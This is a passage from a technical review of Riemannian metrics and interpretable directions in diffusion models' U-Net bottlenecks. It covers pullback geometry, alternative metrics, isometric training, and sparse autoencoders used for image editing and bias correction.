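Each photograph has its own basis, so someone who has found a direction for curly hair in one would have to search through 50 directions again for the next. Park and colleagues avoid this by transferring the direction through h-space. They take the matching vector $u$, project it onto the new image's tangent space, rescale it to length 1 and convert it back into a change to $x_t$.

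For example, suppose h-space has three dimensions and the new tangent space is the plane of the first two. If $u=(0.6,0,0.8)$, the projection is $(0.6,0,0)$ and the rescaled vector is $(1,0,0)$, about 53° away from the old direction. Rescaling restores the vector's length but not the component that projection removed, so a transferred direction can have unit length even if little of the original remains.

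The last step of the algorithm in the earlier version reuses the h-space coefficients to change the noisy image. If the new vector in h-space is $0.8u'_1+0.6u'_2$, where the primes mark the new image's basis, the change to its noisy image is $0.8v'_1+0.6v'_2$. An exact inversion would also divide each coefficient by its singular value.

Park and colleagues call the transfer parallel transport, which in geometry means carrying a vector along a path while continually correcting it so that it stays tangent to the surface. They replace the path with a single projection and justify this by assuming that h-space is Euclidean, meaning that ordinary straight-line distances apply in it. But a surface in a flat space can still be curved, like the surface of a globe in ordinary three-dimensional space, and a single projection between distant points on it can give a different result from transport along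 the surface. The projection is reasonable when the two tangent spaces are nearly parallel.

In Park and colleagues' examples, a direction from one image had the same effect on others at $T$, but transferred poorly at $0.6T$. This is compatible with the result of Kwon and colleagues, even though they added one averaged smile shift to many faces from $T$ down to $t=513$. They added a fixed vector directly to $h_t$, whereas Park and colleagues had to fit the direction into 50 dimensions and then turn it into a change to $x_t$. The smile shift also began at $T$, so its later part may have contributed little.

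### How tangent spaces differ between images and timesteps

To compare two tangent spaces, Park and colleagues use principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one space and a direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on until there are 50. The distance combines them:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{50}\theta_k^2}$$

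Two planes that meet in a line at 30° have principal angles of 0° and 30°, so the distance between them is 0.52 radians. With 50 angles, the maximum distance is $\sqrt{50}\times\pi/2\approx11.1$. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of the face model's h-space would be about 10.9 apart. The formula does not use the singular values, so the fiftieth direction counts as much as the first.

The average distance between the tangent spaces of 15 samples was smallest at $T$ and grew during generation, which fits the transfer results. The tangent spaces may be closer at $T$ because the inputs are all nearly pure noise, so the network responds to them similarly. Later, each noisy image contains a different picture.

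The fixed cut at 50 directions may also add to the growth. In the earlier version, Park and colleagues chose the number of directions by a threshold on their share of the singular values. For faces and dogs, the number rose from about 25 at $T$ to about 100 at $0.25T$, because the singular values became more equal. When many directions are almost equally strong, small differences between images decide which ones make the top 50, and the distance between tangent spaces increases even if the network's overall response differs little. (These counts are for a simplified bottleneck, which added up each of the 512 features over the grid.)

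The basis vectors also change from coarse to fine during generation. Park and colleagues computed their power spectrum, which separates broad patches of light and dark (low frequencies) from fine grain (high frequencies). High frequencies made up a larger share later in generation than at $T$. This agrees with the order in which generation adds detail, and with the idea that the coarse bottleneck grid averages out the noise.

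Park and colleagues then compared tangent spaces at different timesteps. In models trained on celebrity faces or flowers, the spaces stayed fairly similar throughout generation, but in the ImageNet model they changed more. Kwon and colleagues had also found h-space less uniform in an ImageNet model, but across images rather than timesteps. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the dataset, which they did not measure separately. The alignment of the face photographs could also explain it.

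### How much the prompt matters

Park and colleagues drew 50 captions at random from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and compared the tangent spaces that the captions produced in Stable Diffusion. The more similar two captions were, as measured by CLIP, the closer their tangent spaces tended to be. This relation weakened as generation proceeded.

The distance between the tangent spaces for different captions stayed large until about $0.7T$ and then fell. Park and colleagues conclude that the prompt influences generation less in the later steps. Together with the comparison of 15 samples, which did not involve prompts, this suggests that the network's response depends increasingly on the image already forming.

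Their conclusion is somewhat broader than their measurement, which covers only the layers up to the bottleneck. The expanding half of the U-Net has its own cross-attention, so the prompt could still affect the picture there even as its effect on $J$ fades. Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues found that swapping the bottleneck in Stable Diffusion 2 hardly changed the picture, so effects outside the bottleneck could matter a lot in this family of models.

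### Averages and paths in the earlier version

In the earlier version, Park and colleagues also looked for directions that would work on every image. They matched the most similar directions across samples at $T$, averaged them, and projected the average onto the tangent space of each new image. The averaged directions turned heads or changed age or fur in the same way in different images. In Stable Diffusion, each prompt needed its own set of averaged directions. One such direction zoomed out from the scene.

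In the same paper, PCA on bottleneck activations gave directions that mainly changed the overall colour or distorted the picture. Haas and colleagues got much better results from PCA, possibly because they ran it separately at each timestep. Activations pooled across timesteps also vary with the noise level.

To make a larger edit, the earlier method took a short step along $v$, computed the new Jacobian, projected the direction onto the new tangent space and repeated the process to keep going in the same direction. This is called geodesic shooting. Park and colleagues then compared three kinds of path for 50 pairs of images, dividing each path into 30 pieces and adding up the distances between neighbouring tangent spaces. The average total was 10.29 for straight-line blending of the noisy images, 7.69 for blending by rotation and 5.98 for geodesic shooting.

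They infer that the noisy images lie on a curved surface that the straight path leaves. A simpler explanation for much of the gap may be that straight-line blending reduces the norm of the noisy images, as it does for bottleneck activations, and the network rarely received inputs with such small norms in training. The score adds up how much the tangent space turns along the path, rather than the pullback lengths of the steps, so a low score does not prove that a path is the shortest under the metric.

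### Where the edits fail

In one example from the 2023 study, adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man. In the earlier version, giving a man long hair turned him into a woman. Park and colleagues attribute both changes to the training pictures, which contain few bearded women and few men with long hair. The Jacobian measures how strongly a direction affects $h_t$, and a direction that changes hair and gender together can easily have a stronger effect than one that changes hair alone.

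Stable Diffusion was harder to edit. Some directions changed the image abruptly as the edit strength increased, and directions found at $T$ changed it drastically and unpredictably, except in landscapes without a main object. This is a problem because broad changes have to be made early. With prompts, the method could also lose a subject's identity or alter the background, and it worked poorly when the new shape was very different from the original, as in turning a giraffe into a tiger.

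Park and colleagues suggest that $x_t$ separates identity from other attributes less well than h-space does, citing earlier work in which h-space edits preserved identity. But He, Xiong and colleagues later measured a sharp drop in identity similarity for the Asyrp smile shift, which weakens this contrast.

Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, tried the approach again with an intermediate U-Net layer and the four strongest directions. Moderate shifts made mostly local changes, and larger ones distorted shapes and added high-contrast outlines. Directions in the prompt's vectors, chosen for their effect on the noise estimate, changed the content more broadly. This comparison also relies on selected pictures, and the researchers developed the prompt-based method themselves. They counted local changes as a weakness because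 they wanted more varied pictures, but someone retouching a portrait might prefer local changes.

### Linear does not mean Euclidean

Park and colleagues justify Euclidean distance in h-space by citing Kwon and colleagues' observation that shifts there behave linearly. But linearity concerns whether effects add up, and a metric must also specify their relative sizes. If a bottleneck had one number for smiling and one for age, their effects could add up perfectly without one unit of smiling being as large a change as one unit of age.

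The units may even be arbitrary. If we multiplied the smile number in a simple network by 10 and divided the weights that use it by 10, the pictures would stay the same and shifts would still add up. But smiling would count ten times as much in the pullback metric and could become the top singular vector. Normalisation layers restrict such rescaling in a real U-Net, but the training loss never compares distances in h-space, so we have no reason to expect it to make Euclidean distance match differences in meaning.

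The lion edits are also evidence against a close match between geometry in h-space and meaning. The top three directions are perpendicular to one another in $x_t$, and so are their effects on $h_t$. Yet all three made the animal more like a lion, when they should have changed different attributes if perpendicular changes in h-space had separate meanings.

Sun and colleagues, who edit by rotation, use a different geometry. They rescale the bottleneck activations at each timestep to length 1 and treat them locally as points on a sphere. The two geometries nearly match for very small steps along the sphere, but they differ for changes that only make $h_t$ longer, which have nonzero length in the Euclidean metric and zero length on the sphere.

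### Directions with zero length

A Riemannian metric in the strict sense gives every nonzero step a positive length, as *Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) explains. The pullback metric for the face model is degenerate, like the one in the two-pixel example, because it gives some nonzero steps zero length. Its $J$ maps 196,608 numbers to 32,768, so at least 163,840 independent directions have no effect on $h_t$ to first order. With the simplified bottleneck of 512 numbers in the earlier version, there are at least 196,096 such directions.

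Some of this loss is useful, because a measure of content should ignore noise that averages out over a patch. But a zero-length step can still change the picture visibly, because the skip connections carry the change to the output. The metric may therefore partly miss changes in colour, if the bottleneck responds to colour as weakly as the swaps by Jeong and colleagues suggest.

The degeneracy has little effect on the local basis, since the top singular vectors exist whether or not other directions have zero length. It is a bigger problem for distances and geodesics between images. Two different noisy images can be at distance zero, and a path can move along the zero-length directions without getting longer, so the shortest path is not unique.

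In Stable Diffusion, $h_t$ has more dimensions than $x_t$, so the dimensions alone do not force any direction to have zero length. But directions with very small singular values would cause nearly the same problem.

### If the distances are only roughly right

Suppose the right length for a change in h-space is always between one and two times its Euclidean length. A direction with a singular value of 3 would then rank above one with a singular value of 1, because its corrected length is at least 3 and the other's is at most 2. Directions with singular values of 1.1 and 1 could switch order. The strongest directions at $T$, where a few singular values are much larger than the rest, are therefore more reliable than those found later.

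Whether the edits worked does not depend on the assumption. The metric chose the directions, but the results can be judged from the images. The same is true of the transfers that succeeded at $T$ and did poorly at $0.6T$. The shift from coarse to fine patterns should also hold despite a moderate error, since it is a broad trend and agrees with what Ho and colleagues saw in the generated images.

Angles between tangent spaces are more sensitive. The results for captions and the 15 samples probably hold as trends, because each compares spaces within a single model at the same timestep. The comparison of faces with ImageNet is weaker, because it also requires distances to be comparable across noise levels and separately trained networks.

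Lengths of long paths are the least reliable, because errors can build up and the degeneracy remains. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) applies the same kind of pullback metric more cautiously. It approximates the length of a short step by the straight-line distance between the activations of neighbouring points, and claims this only for small steps and moderate curvature at a fixed timestep.

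## Other Riemannian metrics for diffusion models

Park and colleagues took their distances from h-space, where the scale of each feature may be an accident of training. One remedy is to measure distance in a space with fixed units. *Pulling back information geometry* (Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues, 2022) gives the reasoning for autoencoders. The points of a latent space can be relabeled without changing the images the model generates, so the length of a latent path should be the length of the path its images trace. In a diffusion model, this would mean pulling distance back from the finished image to the noise, but there is a mathematical obstacle to doing so.

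### Why distances from the finished image are flat

Suppose an autoencoder has one latent number, which it decodes to points on a circle of radius 1. The geodesic between two points a quarter of the circle apart follows the shape of the data, along an arc of length 1.57. The straight chord is shorter, at 1.41, but it leaves the circle, and the decoder can only produce points on the circle.

Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*, prove that this cannot happen between the starting noise and the finished image of a diffusion model. With very small steps, a deterministic sampler such as DDIM maps each $x_T$ to exactly one $x_0$ and can be reversed, and both have the same number of dimensions. The proof has three steps:

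1. Under the pullback metric, the length of a path through the noise is the ordinary pixel-space length of the corresponding path of finished images.
2. No path between two images $x_a$ and $x_b$ is shorter than the straight line $(1-s)x_a+s\,x_b$, with $s$ going from 0 to 1.
3. Every image on that line has its own starting noise. These noises form a path, and that path is the geodesic.

So the geodesic between two faces decodes to a pixel blend, which looks like a double exposure at the midpoint. The distance between the faces is their pixel distance, which can be computed without the model. In the circle example, this is like having a decoder that can produce every point in the plane, so the path can follow the chord. The proof also covers noisy images at intermediate timesteps. In Stable Diffusion, the one-to-one map reaches only the compressed code, not the pixels, so the geodesics are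 linear blends of codes.

### Whether the objection reaches h-space

Karczewski and colleagues describe the work of Park and colleagues as geometry on lower-dimensional codes, but do not test their own objection on it. The following is an inference from their proof, not a published result.

The first step of the proof holds for any smooth map, so under the h-space metric, the length of a path of noisy images is the ordinary length of the path of their bottleneck activations. The rest of the proof depends on whether the U-Net can produce the activations on the straight line between two endpoints.

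In the face model, $h_t$ has fewer dimensions than $x_t$. If the Jacobian has full rank, meaning that all 32,768 numbers in $h_t$ can change independently, small changes to $x_t$ can produce every activation near the current one. Short geodesics are then straight lines in h-space, and the distance between nearby noisy images is the straight-line distance between their activations. The geometry is flat here too, but a straight line in h-space does not correspond to blending pixels. Many paths of noisy images produce the same line, and perhaps only some of them look realistic. Over longer distances, the U-Net may be unable to produce the activations in between, in which case the geodesic has to bend.

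In Stable Diffusion, $h_t$ has 81,920 dimensions and $x_t$ has 16,384. With the prompt and timestep fixed, the activations that the U-Net can produce therefore form a surface of at most 16,384 dimensions within the larger space, like the circle in the plane. A straight line between two points on this surface will usually leave it, so the proof fails at its third step and the geodesics can be curved. The curvature could reflect the pictures or only the network's nonlinear layers.

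| Map | Dimensions | Geodesics |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN's style vector to a picture | 512 → 196,608 | Can curve with the set of possible pictures |
| Starting noise to picture, face model | 196,608 → 196,608 | Pixel blends |
| $x_t$ to $h_t$, face model | 196,608 → 32,768 | Straight in h-space, at least over short distances if the rank is full |
| $x_t$ to $h_t$, Stable Diffusion | 16,384 → 81,920 | Can curve |

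If the Jacobian of the face model has full rank, its complete tangent space in h-space is all of h-space for every noisy image. The differences that Park and colleagues measured between tangent spaces would then come entirely from keeping only the 50 strongest directions. These differences show that the network's sensitivity varies between images, but not that the activations lie on a curved surface.

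### Training the U-Net to distort less

Hahm, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, still measure distance in h-space but retrain the network. They noticed that a path between the starting noises for two pictures of men could pass through noise that produces a picture of a woman. They attribute this to distortion, in which equal steps in $x_t$ cause unequal steps in $h_t$. Their training pushes the downsampling half of the U-Net towards a scaled isometry, a map that multiplies all lengths by the same constant and therefore preserves angles and geodesics.

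Let $J$ be the Jacobian of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$, and let $R=J^{\mathsf T}J$. Pure noise vectors all have nearly the same length, so Hahm and colleagues treat $x_t$ as a point on a sphere and measure input steps along its surface. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{iso}}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{tr}(R^2)\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{tr}(R)\big]^2}$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and $\mathbb E$ averages over noisy images. For a single image, $\operatorname{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the squared singular values and $\operatorname{tr}(R^2)$ the sum of their fourth powers. With singular values of 2 and 0.1, the loss is $16.0001/4.01^2\approx0.995$. With two equal singular values it is 0.5, the minimum for two dimensions. Multiplying all the singular values by the same number changes nothing, so the loss does not fix the overall scale.

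They add this term to the usual denoising loss with a weight of 0.0001 and apply it only in the noisier half of the timesteps, where the sphere is a good approximation. They estimate the traces from products of $J$ with random vectors. One product takes 0.6 seconds, while computing the full Jacobian takes 203 seconds and 24 gigabytes.

They measure smoothness with perceptual path length (PPL), the LPIPS distance between images from two neighbouring points on a path, divided by the squared step size. A lower PPL means a smoother change.

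| Model | PPL before → after | FID before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 126 → 101 | 10.19 → 10.50 |
| Churches | 2,028 → 1,559 | 10.56 → 12.10 |
| Bedrooms | 4,515 → 3,809 | 11.95 → 12.02 |
| Celebrity faces, in pixels | 648 → 455 | 15.89 → 16.18 |
| Celebrity faces, in compressed code | 439 → 397 | 10.79 → 11.46 |

PPL fell by 10% to 30%, and image quality became slightly worse in every case. The drop in quality may be larger than the table shows, because the conference poster by Hahm and colleagues reports FID rising from 10.27 to 12.50 on CIFAR-10, from 10.56 to 13.01 on churches and from 9.49 to 11.95 on bedrooms. The poster's bedroom score after training, 11.95, is the same as the paper's score before training. A lower PPL can also come from less varied pictures, since a generator that always produced the same face would have a PPL of zero.

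On celebrity faces, treating the noise as a sphere instead of a flat space lowered PPL from 619 to 455 and FID from 16.60 to 16.18. But the result is still far from an isometry. The average ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest fell from 497 before training to 180 after it, whereas an isometry has a ratio of 1. The face model cannot be an exact isometry, because some of its steps have zero length.

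The method assumes that Euclidean distance is the right distance to use in h-space, so it cannot directly justify that choice. It offers some indirect support, because making steps in h-space more even also made the finished pictures change more evenly. But the training may have changed h-space itself, so this is weaker evidence about the original model.

### Comparing sets of possible images

At a high noise level, a noisy image $x_t$ could have come from almost any face in the training data, and at a low level only from a few nearly identical ones. Each $x_t$ therefore defines a probability distribution over clean images. The Fisher–Rao metric measures a step in $x_t$ by how much it changes this distribution.

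For a bell curve with standard deviation $s$, a small sideways shift of $d$ has Fisher–Rao length $d/s$. A shift of 0.1 has length 0.1 if $s=1$ but length 1 if $s=0.1$, because the same shift makes narrow curves much easier to tell apart. In general, the squared length of a small step is twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the distributions at its two ends.

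Karczewski and colleagues propose this metric as an alternative to the flat one. It would also fail if applied only to the starting noise $x_T$, which contains almost no information about the clean image. All starting noises therefore define nearly the same distribution, and the distances between them are close to zero. Choosing an earlier timestep would be arbitrary, so they add the timestep as a coordinate and measure distances between points $(x_t,t)$ in what they call spacetime. A path between two clean images can then increase in noise until the two distributions overlap, cross there, and return to zero noise.

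The length is fairly easy to compute. In the notation used here, the squared length of a short step is approximately

$$\Delta\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_t}{1-\alpha_t}\right)\cdot\Delta P_t-\frac12\,\Delta\!\left(\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\right)\Delta Q_t$$

where $\Delta$ is the change over the step. $P_t$ is the predicted clean image, which estimates the average of the compatible clean images, and $Q_t$ is their average squared length. If $t$ stays fixed, the second term vanishes and the squared length depends only on the changes in $x_t$ and $P_t$. One can therefore measure a path without generating any finished images.

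In a model trained on ImageNet, the geodesic passed through noisier states when the two pictures were less alike. This fits Karczewski and colleagues' interpretation that adding noise removes what is specific to the first picture and denoising supplies what is specific to the second. They call the path's length the diffusion edit distance. On random pairs from ten classes, its correlation with LPIPS, an estimate of perceived difference, was close to zero (about −0.07). It agreed better with SSIM (0.53), an older score that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Finding the path for one pair took about six minutes, while LPIPS took a fraction of a second.

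They also report that geodesics from the starting noise to the finished image are almost indistinguishable from a deterministic sampler's path. If so, the metric would help explain sampling as a kind of shortest route. But they started the search from the sampler's own path and took 600 optimisation steps with a learning rate of 0.0001, which can move each number by only about 0.06 in total, whereas the numbers in the starting noise have a standard deviation of 80. In a one-dimensional example with a larger learning rate, the geodesics were visibly straighter than the sampler's paths at high noise.

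The clearest success is outside image generation. Karczewski and colleagues looked for routes between two stable shapes of a small molecule, described by two angles, that avoid high-energy shapes. The highest energy along their routes averaged 37.4, close to the lower bound of 36.4, compared with 42.5 for the best competing method. For images, they present an interpretable path but no measured improvement in editing or interpolation.

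### Taking distance from the score

Saito and Matsubara avoid h-space because the skip connections let information bypass it. They use the score $s_\theta(x_t,t)$, which points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable fastest. The network already supplies it, as $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. If $J_s$ is the Jacobian of the score with respect to $x_t$, the squared length of a small step $v$ is

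$$\lVert v\rVert_s^2=\lVert J_s v\rVert^2$$

Suppose realistic images form a thin surface. The score near the surface points back towards it, so a step off the surface changes the score much more than a step along it. Short paths therefore tend to run alongside the realistic images.

A small example shows how much this differs from the Fisher–Rao metric. Take data points in a plane, spread with a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, and add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. At this fixed noise level, the two formulas give these lengths to a step of ordinary length 1:

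| Direction | Fisher–Rao | Score-based |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, along the data | 1.79 | 0.80 |
| Vertical, away from the data | 0.39 | 3.85 |

The Fisher–Rao and score-based metrics rank steps in opposite orders. Moving a noisy point away from the data hardly affects which clean points it could have come from, so the step is short under the Fisher–Rao metric, but the score changes a lot, so the step is long under the score-based metric. One would look for long Fisher–Rao steps to change what a picture shows, much as Park and colleagues look for long steps under their metric, and for short score-based steps to keep the picture realistic.

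By the same proof, this metric is also flat wherever $J_s$ is invertible, because the score has as many dimensions as $x_t$. Its geodesics are straight lines in the space of scores, as Saito and Matsubara note. These are not generally straight lines in pixel space, so they need not produce double exposures. The problem with the metric from the finished image is that its geodesics are pixel blends, not that it is flat.

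Saito and Matsubara tested the metric on a C-shaped cloud of points, where they could compute the density along each path. The standard deviation of the density was 0.070 for their geodesics, 0.083 for blending by rotation and 0.161 for straight lines, so their paths stayed at a more constant distance from the data. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, hundreds of the 16,384 singular values of $J_s$ were close to zero at low noise. This finding about the model is separate from any gain in interpolation, and suggests that realistic pictures can vary locally in a few hundred independent ways.

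To interpolate between two pictures, the method inverts both to $0.6T$ and connects the noisy codes by rotation. It then adjusts nine codes in between for 500 steps to reduce the sum of squared score differences between neighbours, and denoises the result. In a test on video, the method reconstructed the middle frame of three. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Clips | Rotation | Paths through high density | Score-based metric |
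|---|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 9.9 | 13.3 | 8.8 |
| People | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Indoor and outdoor views | 3.8 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

All three methods in the table first adjust the prompt to fit the two outer frames. In their main comparison, Saito and Matsubara ran rotation without this adjustment, which made their metric's advantage look much larger. On natural scenes, the adjustment alone reduced rotation's error from 15.4 to 9.9, and the metric reduced it further to 8.8. The method that favours high-density regions tended to smooth away texture such as ripples on water.

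Interpolations looked best at noise levels of $0.4T$ to $0.6T$, but lower levels tended to do better on such scores even when the images were distorted. With no added noise, a second face appeared behind the first and merged with it.

The metric also improved ordinary generation. Classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect on the noise estimate, can push images away from realistic ones. Saito and Matsubara reduced the component of this push that was large under their metric. At strong guidance, this lowered FID from 17.28 to 16.04 with the same CLIP similarity, but took about three times the computation. They approximated the correction iteratively. At moderate guidance, FID was 13.81 after one iteration, 13.12 after two and 23.03 after three, an increase they attribute to accumulating numerical errors. The gain therefore depends on stopping early, so it supports the geometry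 less strongly than the C-shaped example does.

### Carrying StyleGAN's controls into h-space

Sun and colleagues return to h-space but take the meaning of each edit from StyleGAN, where changing a single internal channel can have a local, nameable effect. Their method, GeoNaviDiff, groups channels with similar effects and keeps those that a vision-language model or a person finds meaningful. It then trains one network to reproduce their effects at the bottleneck of a frozen diffusion model:

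1. Find StyleGAN's closest reconstruction of a photograph, and make a second version with one channel changed.
2. Add the same noise to the photograph, the reconstruction and the edited version, and record their bottleneck activations.
3. Scale the three activations to length 1, which places them on a sphere. The shortest arc from the reconstruction to the edited version gives the direction and size of the edit.
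4. Carry this direction along the sphere to the photograph's activation.
5. Train the network to predict the result from the channel change, the timestep and the photograph's activation.

The fourth step is needed because StyleGAN's reconstruction differs from the photograph. A direction measured from the photograph to the edited version would include the reconstruction error, so it would be nonzero even with no edit.

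Let $p_R$ and $p_N$ be the scaled activations of the reconstruction and the photograph, and $\xi$ the direction at $p_R$. Parallel transport along the arc gives

$$\xi^*=\xi-\frac{\xi\cdot p_N}{1+p_R\cdot p_N}\,(p_R+p_N)$$

For example, let $p_R=(1,0,0)$, $p_N=(0,1,0)$ and $\xi=(0,0.5,0)$, which points from $p_R$ towards $p_N$. The formula gives $(-0.5,0,0)$, which has the same length and continues along the same circle. The single projection that Park and colleagues use in place of transport gives zero, because it removes the part of $\xi$ along $p_N$, and $\xi$ is parallel to $p_N$.

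To edit a photograph, Sun and colleagues rotate its activation by the predicted amount and restore its original length. Their method uses one network for all the selected channels, whereas Asyrp needs a separately trained network for each attribute. Their edits also had less effect outside the intended region. The OFlow score, which measures this effect, was 0.08 against 0.18 for Asyrp on faces, 0.07 against 0.15 on animals and 0.06 against 0.19 on cars. On animals, FID was 13.7 against 20.9. When they added the parts of the method one at a time, the example pictures kept the person's identity better after the switch from addition to rotation. This is more specific evidence for the rotation than the overall scores are.

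These gains are in editing and do not show that h-space is naturally spherical. Any set of vectors scaled to length 1 lies on a sphere, and distances there are angles, which do not depend on how the U-Net responds to its input. The semantic directions also come from StyleGAN. GeoNaviDiff shows that a network can translate another generator's controls into useful bottleneck shifts, provided a StyleGAN exists for the same kind of image.

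## Sparse autoencoders on the bottleneck of small image models

GeoNaviDiff takes the meaning of its edits from StyleGAN, and Asyrp takes it from CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is trained on the bottleneck activations alone. It breaks each activation into parts, and researchers then find out what the parts do to the picture. The method comes from research on language models, where it addresses a general obstacle to interpreting a network's activations.

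### More concepts than numbers

A single number in a network's activations often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. If one number rises for glasses, dark backgrounds and beards, we can't tell from its value which of them is in the picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes one proposed cause, superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has numbers by assigning each concept a direction in activation space instead of a single number.

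Suppose a bottleneck cell has only two numbers but represents three attributes: a smile along $(1,0)$, glasses along $(-0.6,0.8)$ and a hat along $(-0.6,-0.8)$. The first number changes with all three, so it is polysemantic. But a face with only glasses, at strength 2, has the activation $(-1.2,1.6)$, which lies exactly along the glasses direction, so the attribute is still recoverable.

Superposition works only if few concepts are active at once. Two random directions in the 512 dimensions of a real bottleneck cell have a typical cosine of about 0.044, so each active concept slightly changes the measured strength of the others. With ten other concepts active at strength 1, this error is typically about 0.14, and with 512 it is about 1, as large as the signal from the concept itself.

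### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of strengths $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

$$z=\operatorname{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and a column together with its strength makes up one feature. A common training loss is

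$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages the network from using many features at once.

The autoencoder can rebuild the face with glasses if the three directions above are both the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the offsets are zero. The dot products of $(-1.2,1.6)$ with the three directions are $-1.2$, $2$ and $-0.56$. ReLU leaves $z=(0,2,0)$, and the decoder returns $2\times(-0.6,0.8)=(-1.2,1.6)$, which is an exact reconstruction from one feature.

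A face with a smile at strength 2 and glasses at strength 1 has activation $(1.4,0.8)$. The dot products are 1.4, −0.2 and −1.48, so $z=(1.4,0,0)$ and the reconstruction is $(1.4,0)$. The autoencoder underestimates the smile and misses the glasses. Strengths of 2 and 1 would reconstruct the activation exactly, but this encoder can't produce them because the two directions aren't orthogonal.

The L1 penalty also makes features weaker than they should be. For the face with glasses, a strength of $z$ gives a loss of $(2-z)^2+\lambda z$, which is smallest at $z=2-\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.4$, the best strength is 1.8 instead of 2. The autoencoder can also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving a strength and doubling its decoder column. To prevent this, implementations often fix the length of the decoder columns, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

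The main alternative is top-k, which keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage, and $k$ sets the number of active features directly. But it allows the same number of features for a patch of blank wall as for an eye. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a variant that keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more features than others.

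Both designs can produce dead features, which never become active. If the encoder's value for a feature is negative on all the training data, ReLU always outputs zero, and a small change to the feature's weights has no effect on the loss, so training cannot revive it. With top-k, the same happens to a feature that is never among the $k$ largest. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) names dead features as one of the main difficulties in studying large autoencoders on language models. Dead features can make the dictionary (the full set of decoder columns) much smaller in practice than its nominal size.

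Principal components, which Haas and colleagues used in h-space, also express activations as sums of directions. But 512 numbers allow at most 512 components, all perpendicular, and nearly every activation contains some of each. In the two-number example, principal components could give only two perpendicular axes for three attributes. A sparse autoencoder can learn tens of thousands of directions at any angle to one another and use only a few of them at a time. However, its directions are less definite because they depend on the size of its dictionary, the penalty and the random start of training, whereas principal components follow from the data and come in order of variance.

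### Changing one unit at one timestep

Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024), in *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, applied sparse autoencoders to the bottleneck to detect interpretable directions automatically with little computation. They found that changing a single unit of $z$ at a single timestep meaningfully changed the generated image.

Intervening at a single timestep is notable because a one-off change reaches later steps only through the noisy image, which is why Asyrp repeats its shift. The result shows that some features, unlike random bottleneck directions, can cause a recognisable change, but it does not show how many do so or how cleanly.

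### Features picked by a classifier

In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a top-k autoencoder without labels, then used a classifier to find the features related to gender, age and race. They generated 35,000 pictures with a face model called P2 and recorded the activations of the U-Net's middle block. The dictionary has 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at a time, and the same dictionary is used for all timesteps.

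Their classifier predicts an attribute such as gender from the bottleneck activations. To score a feature, they raise all the features together from zero to their actual strengths and add up how much the change in this one feature alters the classifier's output along the way. They sum the scores over 1,000 generated pictures and keep the 30 highest-scoring features for gender. They found that an edit with too few features can miss attributes that matter, such as hairstyle. So the dictionary contains several features for things that go with gender, rather than one feature for gender itself.

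To edit a picture, they multiply the chosen strengths by a constant, about 1.4 to 1.5 for gender, and add only the resulting difference to the original activation:

$$h'=h+W_{\text{dec}}(z'-z)$$

In the example with the smile and glasses, doubling the smile feature from 1.4 to 2.8 adds $(1.4,0)$ to the activation $(1.4,0.8)$ and gives $(2.8,0.8)$. Replacing the activation with the decoder's full output would give $(2.8,0)$ and erase the remaining trace of the glasses. The difference formula preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

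A sparse autoencoder that reconstructs activations more accurately can be less useful for correcting bias. The supplement to *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* compares images generated from reconstructed activations with the originals. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered the FID between them from 6.86 to 3.71 but made the gender balance harder to correct. Shi and colleagues therefore kept $k$ at 32, even though it gave the worst reconstruction of the three values they tried.

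### A dictionary for single grid cells

CASL, a method by He and colleagues, trains an autoencoder with an L1 penalty. It treats each of the 64 cells of the bottleneck grid as a separate training example of 512 numbers, so a batch of 64 images supplies 4,096 examples. The activations come from 50 timesteps in the noisier half of the diffusion process, and the encoder also receives a learned vector for the timestep. Training took about six hours on one graphics card. In *SharedSAE* (2026), one dictionary covers several U-Net blocks as well as all timesteps.

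Because all the cells share the dictionary, a feature describes what a cell contains regardless of the cell's position. Its strengths over the grid form an 8 by 8 map of where that content occurs. The principal components that Haas and colleagues found were patterns over the whole grid, which is one reason they worked best on aligned faces.

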